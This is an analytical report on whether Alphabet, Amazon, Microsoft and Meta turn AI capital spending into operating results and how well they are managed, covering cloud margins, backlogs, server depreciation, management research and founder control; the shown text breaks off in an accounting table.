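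Oracle's case shows how far AI promises can lift even a very large company's shares while its current results disappoint, and that investors may change their minds within three months. But investors were reacting mainly to expected revenue in September, and the December reaction came with news of more spending. The case is therefore better evidence that investors were too optimistic about AI demand than that they valued spending for its own sake.

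### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of spending

An ideal test would compare two firms with identical results and forecasts but different capex plans, but real results days offer nothing close to that. In October 2026, Alphabet and Amazon both left their capex plans unchanged and reported revenue and earnings below forecasts. Despite the same capex news, Alphabet's shares did about 12 percentage points worse than the S&P 500, while Amazon's did slightly better. One firm's share price can therefore reveal little about how investors judged its spending.

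The timing also makes the reaction to Amazon's results harder to interpret. Amazon's shares fell on October 29, before it reported, on a day when a drop in Alphabet's shares renewed worries about AI spending (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries*, 2026). Amazon's price may therefore have already reflected some of the bad news, which would make the next day's reaction look too mild.

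Averaging over more results days would help, but slowly. Across the 12 results in the table, from October 2025, January and February 2026, and October 2026, the gap between a firm's share move and the S&P 500's had a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. Suppose higher capex plans move share prices by 1% on average, close to what McConnell and Muscarella found for industrial firms. Reducing the typical error in the average to 0.5 points would take (7.5 ÷ 0.5)² = 225 independent results, or 14 years of reports from these four firms. Spending plans that firms announce between results days would give clearer evidence.

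## How well do large technology firms turn AI spending into operating results?

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet earn far more from renting out computing power than they did a year ago, and demand for AI is the most likely reason. There is much less evidence that any of the big four spenders has become more productive by using AI in its own work. None of them publishes its profit from AI, so outsiders must estimate it from several imperfect measures.

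### Cloud revenue and margin

The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's profit and Meta has no cloud customers, so their columns cover the whole company. Meta's figures leave out its $9.9 billion settlement charge.

| | Google Cloud | Amazon's AWS | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.7bn | $46.0bn | $92.3bn | $64.6bn |
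| Revenue growth | 103% | 39% | 19% | 26% |
| Operating income | $11.1bn | $17.8bn | $45.9bn | $22.9bn |
| Operating income a year earlier | $3.6bn | $11.4bn | $38.0bn | $20.5bn |
| Operating margin (share of revenue) | 36% | 39% | 50% | 35% |
| Margin a year earlier | 24% | 35% | 49% | 40% |
| Extra operating income per extra dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 49 cents | 54 cents | 18 cents |

Google Cloud and AWS each turned nearly half of their extra revenue into operating income. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Google Cloud's margin widened again, despite investors' worries that it had peaked in the second quarter. But Meta's costs rose 36% even without the legal charge, much faster than its revenue.

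Cloud margins can be a misleading measure of the return on AI spending because they cover ordinary storage and databases as well as AI. Google Cloud's profit also excludes much of the cost of developing Google's general AI models, since Alphabet records that cost at the corporate level.

Depreciation lags behind spending. If servers and networking equipment keep their usual share of Alphabet's capital spending, its 2026 purchases alone will eventually add about $5.4 billion to quarterly depreciation. That is almost half of Google Cloud's current operating income, although some of the equipment will serve Google's search engine and YouTube. Google Cloud therefore has to keep growing quickly to maintain its margin.

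### Signed contracts not yet delivered

Cloud customers often commit to several years of spending at once, and a supplier's backlog is the part of those commitments it has yet to deliver. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put its commercial backlog at $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% in a year. Alphabet's was $567.7 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), or about 4.6 years of Google Cloud's revenue at its latest rate. Amazon (2026) lists Meta, OpenAI and Oracle among companies that recently signed new agreements with AWS.

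A backlog is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the work will be profitable or whether the customer can pay, which was the worry about Oracle's contracts with OpenAI. It can also depend on very few customers. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, criticized rivals that rely on "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity". But Microsoft had said in January that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns.

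Besides the $924 billion of future purchases, Alphabet has signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that haven't started yet. Together, these commitments are nearly twice its backlog. It has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' data-centre and power costs. If cloud customers cut back, Alphabet would still owe much of this money.

### Paying users and model quality

In July 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, had more than 30 million paid seats, each a subscription for one employee, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). At the original list price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, or about 3% of Microsoft's revenue, though large customers often pay less.

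Three months later, Microsoft gave only growth rates, according to Millward. Daily users had risen by almost 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but these rates are hard to interpret without a starting figure. Renewals would be better evidence of usefulness than seats, because an employer can buy seats for staff who rarely open the product.

User numbers are even weaker evidence of operating results without data on how many people pay. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua, but that total includes people who use it for free, and Google has to pay for the computing power to answer them.

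The quality of a firm's AI models is an even less reliable guide to its operating results, because a firm can profit from other developers' models and can lose money on an excellent model that is expensive to run. Of the four firms, only Google has its own models among the strongest available. Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model (one meant to compete with the most advanced), only in October 2026. Yet AWS earns more than Google Cloud, and Bedrock, its service for running AI models, offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers. Microsoft's Copilot switches between models for the best mix of quality, speed and cost on each task.

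### Return on invested capital

Return on invested capital is a year's after-tax operating income divided by the money invested in the business. It is in principle the most relevant measure because it compares profit with the capital used to earn it. But the firms don't disclose how much of their capital is invested in AI or how much of their profit comes from it, so outsiders can't calculate the return for AI alone.

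A rough substitute is the growth in quarterly operating income, multiplied by four and divided by capex. The result depends heavily on which year's capex one uses.

| | Extra operating income, yearly rate | Share of 2025 capex | Share of planned 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $30bn | 33% | 15% |
| AWS | $26bn | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft, whole firm | $32bn | 27% | 19% |
| Meta, without the legal charge | $9bn | 13% | 7% |

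In the earlier example, $200 billion of equipment lasting six years broke even when it earned about $45 billion a year. After depreciation, that is an operating income of about $11 billion, or 6% of the purchase price. Every figure in the table is above 6%, though Meta's figure in the last column is only just above it.

This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the spending pays off. Some of the profit growth would have happened without new investment, and profits don't yet reflect depreciation on equipment the firms have bought but not put into use. On the other hand, that equipment hasn't earned anything yet, and the capex figures for Alphabet and Amazon include spending outside their cloud businesses. Some AI spending may also be defensive. If Meta would have lost advertisers to a rival without it, the true return is higher than its profit growth suggests.

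### Free cash flow

Three of the four firms have recently spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Alphabet's free cash flow fell from minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter to minus $9.1 billion in the third. Meta's was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier, and Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over 12 months.

Microsoft's free cash flow is probably still positive. Its operations generated $58.0 billion of cash (杨, 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*), and subtracting its capex of $45.2 billion leaves about $13 billion. Microsoft's official figure may differ because its capex total includes some leased equipment that it pays for over time.

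Free cash flow can be negative even when the underlying business is not getting worse. Amazon's cash from operations rose 29% to $168.3 billion over the 12 months, while its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion to about $211 billion. Amazon could make its free cash flow positive by cancelling orders, without becoming any better at AI. Negative free cash flow does show that a firm has a growing need for outside money. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway.

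How worrying this is depends on how much of the capex only maintains the existing business. The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the investor Warren Buffett drew attention to this kind of spending in 1986. Amazon doesn't publish how much of its $211 billion in capex it needed to replace old equipment. If it needed only $80 billion, it would have had about $88 billion left to spend on expansion, but if it needed $180 billion, it would have been about $12 billion short before expanding at all.

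### How long does a server last?

Operating income also depends on how long a firm assumes its servers will last. Extending the assumed life of $100 billion of servers from four years to six leaves total depreciation unchanged but cuts the yearly charge from $25 billion to $16.7 billion. Operating income is then $8.3 billion higher in each of the first four years and $16.7 billion lower in each of the next two, when the servers would otherwise have been fully depreciated.

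For a firm that buys $100 billion of servers every year, the profit advantage of assuming a longer server life eventually disappears. In the fourth year, depreciation would be $67 billion under the longer life and $100 billion under the shorter one, but from the sixth year on it would be $100 billion under both. A longer life therefore raises profit mostly while spending is growing, as it is now.

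Changing the assumed life of servers already in use has a larger immediate effect. Suppose a firm has depreciated $100 billion of servers for two years at $25 billion a year, then extends their life from four years to six. It spreads the remaining $50 billion over four more years, so the yearly charge halves to $12.5 billion. American accounting rules don't require it to restate the first two years.

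Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, attacked these assumptions in late 2025. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, an average of about $59 billion a year. The four firms' operating income was running at about $550 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, excluding Meta's legal charge. Even if the whole $59 billion fell on them, it would reduce their operating income by about a tenth.

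*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the firms once commonly assumed server lives of three or four years, but later normally assumed five or six. In early 2025, before Burry's attack, Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing faster technological change in AI. It also recorded about $920 million of charges, mostly for equipment it had decided to retire early. In the same reporting season, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years. The remaining gap between the two firms is fairly small. On $100 billion of servers, the yearly charge is $20 billion over five years and about $18.2 billion over five and a half.

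From July 2026 Microsoft depreciates its data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15, PYMNTS reports. On $100 billion of buildings, that would cut the yearly charge from $6.7 billion to $4 billion. Lower depreciation raises reported profit, so some of Microsoft's recent profit growth comes from accounting. The change may also lower reported capex, because firms usually count a lease as a purchase if it covers most of a building's life, and a 15-year lease covers only 60% of a 25-year life.

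Nadella defended long server lives at a conference in November 2026, arguing that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Cooper also rejects the accusation of fraud. Firms use similar machines differently, so one might sensibly keep them for three years and another for six. A firm that plans to sell its servers after three years should subtract the expected sale price before calculating depreciation, which narrows the gap between the two firms' annual charges. A firm that assumes too long a life will eventually have to report a loss, as Amazon did.

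Cooper is more concerned about equipment that combines parts with different lives. International rules require firms to depreciate each major part separately, but American rules don't. A $100 million system might be half chips that last four years and half power and cooling equipment that lasts twelve. Depreciating the two parts separately would give an annual expense of $16.7 million at first. Depreciating the system as one asset over eight years would give only $12.5 million, and the firm would have to write off the rest of the chips' cost when it replaced them.

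Nadella's argument is also incomplete because, as Rajgopal points out, old chips that still work don't prove that the investment earned enough. A six-year-old chip may still run well, but if a new one does the same work for a fraction of the cost, customers will pay less for the old chip's work.

Google Cloud's operating income rose by more than Alphabet's assumptions about server lifespans can explain. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter. If all of it was for servers depreciated over six years, and four years would have been correct, depreciation would have been at most $4.2 billion higher. Even if Google Cloud had borne the whole increase, its operating income would have been $6.9 billion, almost double the $3.6 billion it reported a year earlier.

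### Using AI inside the firm

Selling computing power to AI developers requires skill at building and running data centres, but doesn't require the seller to use AI well in its own work. Programming is a natural place to check whether firms use AI well, because AI coding tools spread early and much of the output is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

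One likely reason is that writing code is only part of making software, which also involves deciding what to build, testing and fixing problems. If coding takes 36% of the time and becomes 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changes, the whole job takes about 77% as long, so the team can release about 30% more. The flat downloads suggest that many of the extra releases were not worth much to users. The study isn't specific to the four big spenders, which might do better or worse than other firms.

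More direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, which reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the lab's progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

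The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The lab may have made rapid progress between the two statements, or he may have been using a looser standard. The October statement is better evidence for now because it rests on a measured trend and because a company has little reason to understate how useful its product is.

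Internal use of AI could affect profit most in advertising, since Meta and Google use it to choose which ads people see. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that the number of ads Meta showed rose 10% and the average price rose 14%, which together account for almost all of its advertising growth. Daily users rose 3%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), so Meta showed each user about 7% more ads.

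Better AI could explain both changes. Recommendations that keep people scrolling create more space for ads, and ads that lead to more sales are worth more to advertisers. But Meta could also have shown more ads in the same amount of scrolling, and ad prices rise when advertisers have more to spend. Meta could separate these explanations by showing some users the older system, but readers can't do so from its published totals. Meta's evidence of cost savings is also preliminary. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) describes lower content-processing costs with the company's Muse models, but only in offline tests.

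Google's search engine shows that heavier use does not always bring faster revenue growth. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI had helped searches grow at their fastest rate in five years. Yet Rijo reports that clicks on ads rose only 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, and that the average price per click rose 4%. AI answers may have slowed the growth in clicks by giving people what they need without an ad. Google might still have been right to add the answers, because users could otherwise have left for a rival's chatbot.

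### Where the extra profit came from

Alphabet's and Amazon's company-wide profit growth overstates how much they improved outside their cloud businesses, because unusual charges lowered their 2025 profits. Alphabet's operating income rose by $9.4 billion in a year, partly because a $3.5 billion European fine had reduced the earlier figure. Excluding that fine and a $1.0 billion charge in 2026 for two newer fines, it rose by about $6.9 billion. Google Cloud's operating income rose by $7.5 billion, so the rest of Alphabet, including its AI research, contributed slightly less than a year earlier.

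Amazon's operating income rose by $10.7 billion, but a legal settlement and severance pay had reduced the 2025 figure by $4.3 billion. The remaining $6.4 billion equals the increase at AWS. Amazon's retail business may have improved a little more than this suggests, because most of its annual Prime Day sale moved out of the third quarter in 2026.

Google Cloud and AWS have the clearest operating gains, and AI is almost certainly responsible for much of them. It is hard to think of anything else that would double the revenue of a business as large as Google Cloud in a year. At AWS, the amount of text that Bedrock processes grew almost 17-fold in a year. But some of the demand comes from AI developers that the cloud firms partly own.

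Microsoft probably belongs in the same group, but its accounts make this harder to confirm. Azure's growth rate rose from 40% to 43% and then 48% over three quarters, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* and Microsoft's later results. The company reports Azure's profit with that of Microsoft 365 and server software, in a division that earned $40.6 billion on revenue of $76.8 billion. Office software has long been very profitable, so the division's 53% margin is weak evidence of AI's profitability.

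Of the four firms, Meta has the weakest evidence of turning AI spending into operating results. AI probably helped its advertising revenue, but higher costs absorbed most of the increase. Losses at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, don't explain the lower margin, because they narrowed to $4.1 billion (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*). Excluding the legal charge, Meta's operating income grew by about 11%, but its published figures don't show how much of that growth came from AI.

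## How good is the management of large technology firms?

Nobody has published a measure of management at the largest technology firms that is both rigorous and independent of their financial success. The best research covers other kinds of company, and the best-known rankings partly reflect how rich firms are. The available evidence gives little support to the critics' view that these firms are mediocre, except perhaps in the case of Meta.

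### Measuring management by telephone

Economists long treated management as the part of a firm's productivity that its equipment and staff did not explain. *Bossonomics?* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2008) describes a way to measure management directly, now known as the World Management Survey. An interviewer telephones a factory manager, asks open questions about 18 practices and scores each from 1 to 5. The practices cover how the firm monitors its work, sets targets, and hires, pays and promotes people.

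One question is about tracking performance. A manager who looks at the figures only when output seems low scores 1. A manager who displays progress towards the daily target beside every production line, and discusses the figures with staff each day, scores 5. The managers don't know that anyone is scoring them, and the interviewers know nothing about the firm's financial results.

*Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) reports that the survey had covered 11,383 firms in 34 countries by 2014. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on management had about 43% more sales per worker, or about 17% more after adjusting for equipment, staff education and other differences. Among the minority of firms that were listed, the better-managed ones also had a higher Tobin's Q. Investors therefore seem to value good management at ordinary manufacturers, either directly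 or through the profits it brings.

The scores are rough. When a second interviewer questioned another plant manager at 222 of the firms, the two scores correlated at only 0.51.

Successful firms may simply be able to afford better managers, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants assessed all the firms, then spent four months helping 11, chosen at random, to adopt standard practices such as recording defects by type and paying bonuses for performance. *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that defects fell by about half. Productivity rose 16.6% within a year, and the estimated gain in profit was $325,000 per plant per year.

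*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left. They were still well ahead of the comparison plants.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that management practices raise productivity. But these factories started with dirty floors and disorganised stockrooms, so Google is unlikely to find such easy improvements.

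### Why the survey leaves out big tech

The World Management Survey covers manufacturers with 50 to 5,000 workers. Bloom and his co-authors left out very large firms because one or two plant managers can't speak for a whole company of that size. They also wanted firms that interviewers had never heard of, and an interviewer would already know that Google was highly profitable.

The survey provides only indirect evidence about big tech. Multinationals score well almost everywhere, and larger firms tend to have more structured management, especially in open markets. Scur, Ohlmacher and Van Reenen (2024) confirm this with newer data. But scores are lower where competition is weak, and a US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

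The most useful practices also vary by industry. Bloom and colleagues found that research-heavy industries were relatively strong at managing people, while industries with a lot of equipment were relatively strong at monitoring and targets. Because of AI, several software firms now own enormous amounts of equipment, so the skills they need most may differ from those that made them successful.

### The Drucker ranking

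The Drucker Institute, part of Claremont Graduate University, publishes an annual management ranking that includes big tech. The 2025 edition rates 668 American companies on 34 indicators in five areas: customers, employees, innovation, social responsibility and financial strength (Claremont Graduate University's *Drucker Institute Releases 2025 Management Rankings Highlighting a Year of Balance* (2025)). The indicators come from outside sources, such as employee reviews on Glassdoor and patent counts.

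An average company scores 50, and a score of 70 puts a company in roughly the top 2.5%, according to the Drucker Institute's *Methodology* (2024). The table gives scores from the institute's *Annual Ranking Data* (2025) but omits those for social responsibility. The last column estimates what each firm's overall score would have been with average finances. The estimate uses weights calculated from the institute's published statistics, and these weights closely reproduce all six overall scores.

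| Firm | Overall | Customers | Employees | Innovation | Financial strength | Overall with average finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 87.6 | 56.5 | 78.9 | 69.2 | 139.3 | 72 |
| Apple | 87.6 | 64.7 | 61.9 | 97.1 | 117.0 | 76 |
| Microsoft | 85.2 | 57.7 | 67.3 | 89.0 | 106.7 | 75 |
| Alphabet | 81.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 83.1 | 103.3 | 72 |
| Amazon | 77.9 | 56.0 | 43.7 | 107.3 | 103.1 | 69 |
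| Meta | 63.2 | 34.8 | 49.2 | 82.6 | 95.1 | 55 |

The first five firms in the table took the top five places, and Meta came 66th. If every company had average finances, Apple would replace Nvidia in first place and Microsoft would come second. Meta would be only a little above average, with very poor marks from customers.

These scores can't be used to test whether the stock market rewards competence, because a rising share price itself improves a firm's score. The financial strength area includes the return to shareholders over three years. The direct effect is small, since shareholder return is one of four equally weighted indicators in that area, which counts for about 12% of the total. The indirect effects could be larger, because employees who own shares that have risen sharply may review their employer more kindly.

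The innovation score is a bigger problem because it includes research spending, so a firm can look better managed just by spending more. Critics accuse investors of the same mistake, confusing spending with good management.

A very high score in one area can also make up for a poor one elsewhere. Amazon came fifth overall despite scoring only 43.7 on employees. (Glassdoor reviews come from warehouse workers as well as engineers, so this may reveal little about its AI teams.)

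Intel's fourth place in the Drucker Institute's *Annual Ranking Data* (2024), ahead of Alphabet and Amazon, was more embarrassing. The ranking used data collected up to June 30 of that year. In August, Intel announced about 15,000 job cuts and suspended its dividend, and its shares fell 26% in a day. Its chief executive left at the start of December, about a week before Claremont Graduate University's *Ranking America's Best Management Companies* (2024) announced the results.

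The Drucker Institute admits that its model doesn't always detect headline-grabbing management failures in time. But many of Intel's problems came from earlier executives' decisions, so one terrible year doesn't prove that the company's managers in 2024 were bad. Intel fell to 25th in the institute's 2025 ranking. The institute had not published a 2026 ranking by early December 2026.

### The halo effect

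Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for the tendency to let one impression colour all the others. The business professor Phil Rosenzweig argues in his 2007 book *The Halo Effect* that it distorts much of what people write about companies. When profits and share prices are high, observers see a clear strategy, a strong culture and a visionary leader. When profits and share prices fall, the same observers see arrogance and a lack of direction, even though the firm has barely changed. He cites the network-equipment maker Cisco, which journalists praised during the dot-com boom for its customer focus and its skill at buying companies, then criticised on both counts after the crash.

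Rosenzweig also describes an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1975. Staw asked small groups to forecast a company's sales and earnings, then told randomly chosen groups that they had done well and the rest that they had done badly. People told they had done well remembered better communication and more team spirit in their groups.

Reputation surveys have particular difficulty separating admiration for a company's managers from admiration for its profits. Brown and Perry found in 1994 that past financial results strongly influenced *Fortune*'s ratings. In January 2026 Apple topped *Fortune*'s list of admired companies for the 19th year in a row (Heimer and DeCarlo, 2026). A month earlier, Roberts and Kahn had described its record in AI as sparse and disappointing, though Apple might well deserve first place for other reasons.

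The halo effect also influences explanations of share prices. A journalist who knows that Alphabet's shares rose 62% can easily list things that Alphabet did well. The World Management Survey avoids much of this problem by not telling interviewers about the companies' financial results.

### What good managers change

Researchers have occasionally obtained a technology firm's own personnel records. Hoffman and Tadelis (2018), in *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, used 27 months of records from between 2011 and 2015 to study thousands of managers at a large American technology firm that they don't name. About 95% of employees answered a survey that asked whether they agreed with six statements about their manager, such as that the manager was trustworthy or gave regular coaching. A manager's score was the share of staff who agreed, averaged across the six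 statements.

Predicted staff turnover was 60% lower under a manager at the 90th percentile than under one at the 10th.

An employee who already wants to quit might give a harsh rating whatever the manager does. Hoffman and Tadelis therefore looked at new employees whose manager had been rated before they arrived, and at managers who moved to another location or function. In both cases, employees with higher-rated managers were still less likely to quit, so good managers probably do persuade people to stay.

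It is less clear that good people managers make their staff more productive. Their staff did not get faster pay rises, more promotions or more patents, though engineers' output is hard to measure. This large technology firm did recognise good people managers, giving them better performance ratings, more promotions and larger raises.

Better evidence on productivity comes from simpler work. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) used daily output records for 23,878 workers under 1,940 bosses at a large service company, where a computer timed each customer transaction. Workers changed boss three or four times a year, so the researchers could compare the same person's output under different bosses. Replacing a boss from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a nine-person team's output by about as much as adding another worker.

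These employees handled about ten transactions an hour, which is very different work from designing an AI model. A bad manager of engineers might do more damage by sending a team in the wrong direction for a year, but nobody seems to have measured this as carefully.

Google studied its managers around 2009 in Project Oxygen, partly because many of its engineers thought managers were unnecessary. Its analysts compared the highest- and lowest-rated managers, using staff surveys and performance reviews, and interviewed both groups. They listed eight useful behaviours, including coaching people and not micromanaging them, with technical skill last.

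Google then trained managers in these behaviours and reported that 75% of its worst managers improved significantly. Many would have improved anyway, because part of any low score is bad luck. At the firm that Hoffman and Tadelis studied, a manager who scored 10 points below average one year was typically only 3.7 points below average the next. Google's median rating also rose, from 83% in 2010 to 88% in 2012, according to David Garvin's account in *Harvard Business Review*. Luck is less likely to explain that rise, but without a comparison group it isn't clear how much the training contributed.

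### Fewer managers and bigger teams

Several of these firms have since decided that they have too many managers. Meta told many managers in 2023 to return to non-managerial work or leave. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked every division to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15%. By August 2025 Google had 35% fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier, although many of the former managers stayed on in other roles.

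Lazear and colleagues provide a way to think about the cost. In their model, a boss of quality d who leads N people adds this much to each person's output:

boss's contribution per worker = d/N^θ

θ (theta) depends on what the boss does. If the boss tutors people individually, θ is 1, and doubling the team halves the tutoring each person gets. Team size doesn't matter when the boss gives a lecture that everyone can hear, so θ is 0.

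A firm that makes its teams 15% bigger without changing the number of other staff needs 13% fewer managers. The managers' total contribution also falls by 13% if managing works like tutoring, but stays the same if it works like lecturing. Lazear and colleagues estimate that a typical boss contributes the same as 1.75 typical workers, roughly in line with the difference in pay. If most managing is tutoring, a firm therefore saves little by removing average managers and gains only if it removes the weak ones.

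The model leaves out quicker decisions with fewer meetings, the main benefit Jassy hoped for. None of the three firms has published evidence that its decisions are better or faster as a result. The cuts may well be sensible, but the executives who ordered them had also overseen the build-up of these layers. The cuts could also lose useful practices, as often happened in the Indian factories when managers left.

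### Decisions worth billions

Choosing where to spend is probably the most important part of senior management's job at these firms, and it is easy to judge unfairly. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people read about a doctor's decision to operate. They rated the decision as worse when the patient died than when the patient survived, even though the doctor had known the same facts in both cases.

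A fair judgement depends on what executives knew at the time and whether they responded sensibly as they learned more. By that standard, Meta's investment in virtual reality looks poor. Its Reality Labs division lost about $84 billion from 2020 to 2025 on revenue of about $12 billion. A one-in-ten chance of creating a business worth $1 trillion could have justified that cost. But Meta kept increasing its investment without much sign that customers wanted the product. The division's annual loss rose from $6.6 billion to $19.2 billion, while its annual revenue stayed at around $2 billion from 2021 onwards.

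Meta's smart glasses have done better, with more than 7 million pairs sold in 2025, but they are quite different from the virtual worlds that Mark Zuckerberg promised when he renamed the company in 2021. Apple also had an expensive failure. In 2024 it cancelled an electric car project that had reportedly cost over $10 billion, about an eighth of what Reality Labs had lost by the end of 2025.

Meta's AI group is harder to assess. After its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. By the end of the year Meta had cut about 600 AI jobs, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had announced his departure. Zuckerberg quickly recognised the failure and acted on it, but he had been in charge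 while it developed. The Muse Wonder model did not appear until October 2026, and it is too early to tell whether the new group will earn back its cost.

Apple's trouble with its assistant, Siri, was mainly poor execution. The company announced a much more capable version in June 2024 and advertised it with new iPhones, then postponed it in March 2025 because it wasn't reliable enough. It put a different executive in charge of Siri, and in January 2026 it announced that Google's Gemini models would support its AI features. Advertising a product before it worked was a clear mistake. Apple's separate decision not to build huge data centres could still prove wise.

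The same group of firms has also made some of the most successful investments in business history. Amazon launched its cloud business, AWS, in 2006, when selling computing power was an unusual move for an online retailer. AWS now makes more profit than the rest of the company. Google began designing its own AI chips in 2013, almost a decade before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT caught it unprepared, Google merged its two rival AI laboratories within five months, and by late 2025 its models were among the best. Amazon and Google also bought early stakes in Anthropic.

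Even these successes call for caution, because a single success or failure is weak evidence of managers' judgement. Amazon's management also produced the Alexa voice assistant, part of a devices business that lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. A firm that makes ten independent bets, each with a one-in-five chance of success, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The firms that people study today are also the ones whose bets paid off, since rivals that made equally sensible bets and lost are mostly forgotten.

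### Who can replace a weak chief executive?

Shareholders normally elect the board of directors, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold special shares with ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction f of the company, all in such shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, then:

founder's share of the votes = 10f/(10f + 1 − f)

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, needs only about 9% of the company to have half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls roughly 60% of the votes, so nobody can remove him against his will. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of its votes in 2025. They don't run the company day to day, but they can decide who does. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder.

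Microsoft shows that ordinary shareholders can put pressure on management. By 2013 many investors were unhappy with its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, and an activist fund was pressing for change. When Ballmer announced in August that he would retire, the shares rose about 7% in a day. Investors evidently thought that management quality mattered a great deal and that Microsoft could be better managed.

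Meta's shareholders could not dismiss Mark Zuckerberg in 2022, when the share price fell by almost two-thirds. One investor, Altimeter Capital, published an open letter asking him to cut staff and spending, and he cut both within months. A collapsing share price can therefore influence even a founder who can't be dismissed, partly because he owns so many shares and pays his engineers in them. But he was free to ignore the advice, and losses at Reality Labs kept rising.

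Founder control can also be useful, because it protects managers from the pressure for quick profits that Stein described, and AI may take years to pay off. But research on companies with unequal voting rights is mostly discouraging. Masulis, Wang and Xie found in 2009 that the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the company, the more chief executives were paid, the worse their acquisitions were, and the less capital spending added to the firm's value. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that such companies tend to be valued more highly than similar firms when they first list, but the advantage fades over the years. Alphabet's Google listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so any such advantage may have faded for them.

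Hired chief executives have a different incentive, because most of their pay is in shares. Microsoft's Satya Nadella received $96.5 million for the 2025 financial year, mostly in shares, and in 2021 Amazon gave Jassy a share award worth more than $200 million, which he receives over ten years. Being paid in shares gives them a strong reason to care about shareholders, but Li's study of AI talk suggests that it also gives them a reason to promote whatever raises the share price.

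Share-based pay also rewards luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan showed in 2001 that oil executives earned more when the price of oil rose, which they could not control. An AI boom can enrich a mediocre chief executive and make the board less inclined to look for a better one. Boards can reduce this problem by tying pay to how the firm's shares perform relative to those of other large companies, as Alphabet does for part of Sundar Pichai's pay. Amazon's share awards mostly require executives only to stay at the company, so they encourage weak executives to remain as much as strong ones.

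Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no share awards, so his reward comes from the shares he already owns. Because he owns about 13% of Meta, he bore roughly $11 billion of Reality Labs' $84 billion in losses before tax. Other shareholders bore the remaining $73 billion and did not have enough votes to stop the spending.

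## How does a stake in another company become reported profit?

A stake in another company can raise reported profit without a sale, a dividend or any other payment. Whether it does depends on how much influence the investor has over the company, whether the shares trade on a stock exchange, and whether the investor holds shares or debt. The table gives the main treatments under American accounting rules.

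| Holding | What enters the owner's net income | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control, usually more than half the votes | All of the company's revenue and costs | Alphabet and Wiz |
| Significant influence, usually 20–50% of the votes | The owner's share of the company's profit or loss | Microsoft and OpenAI |
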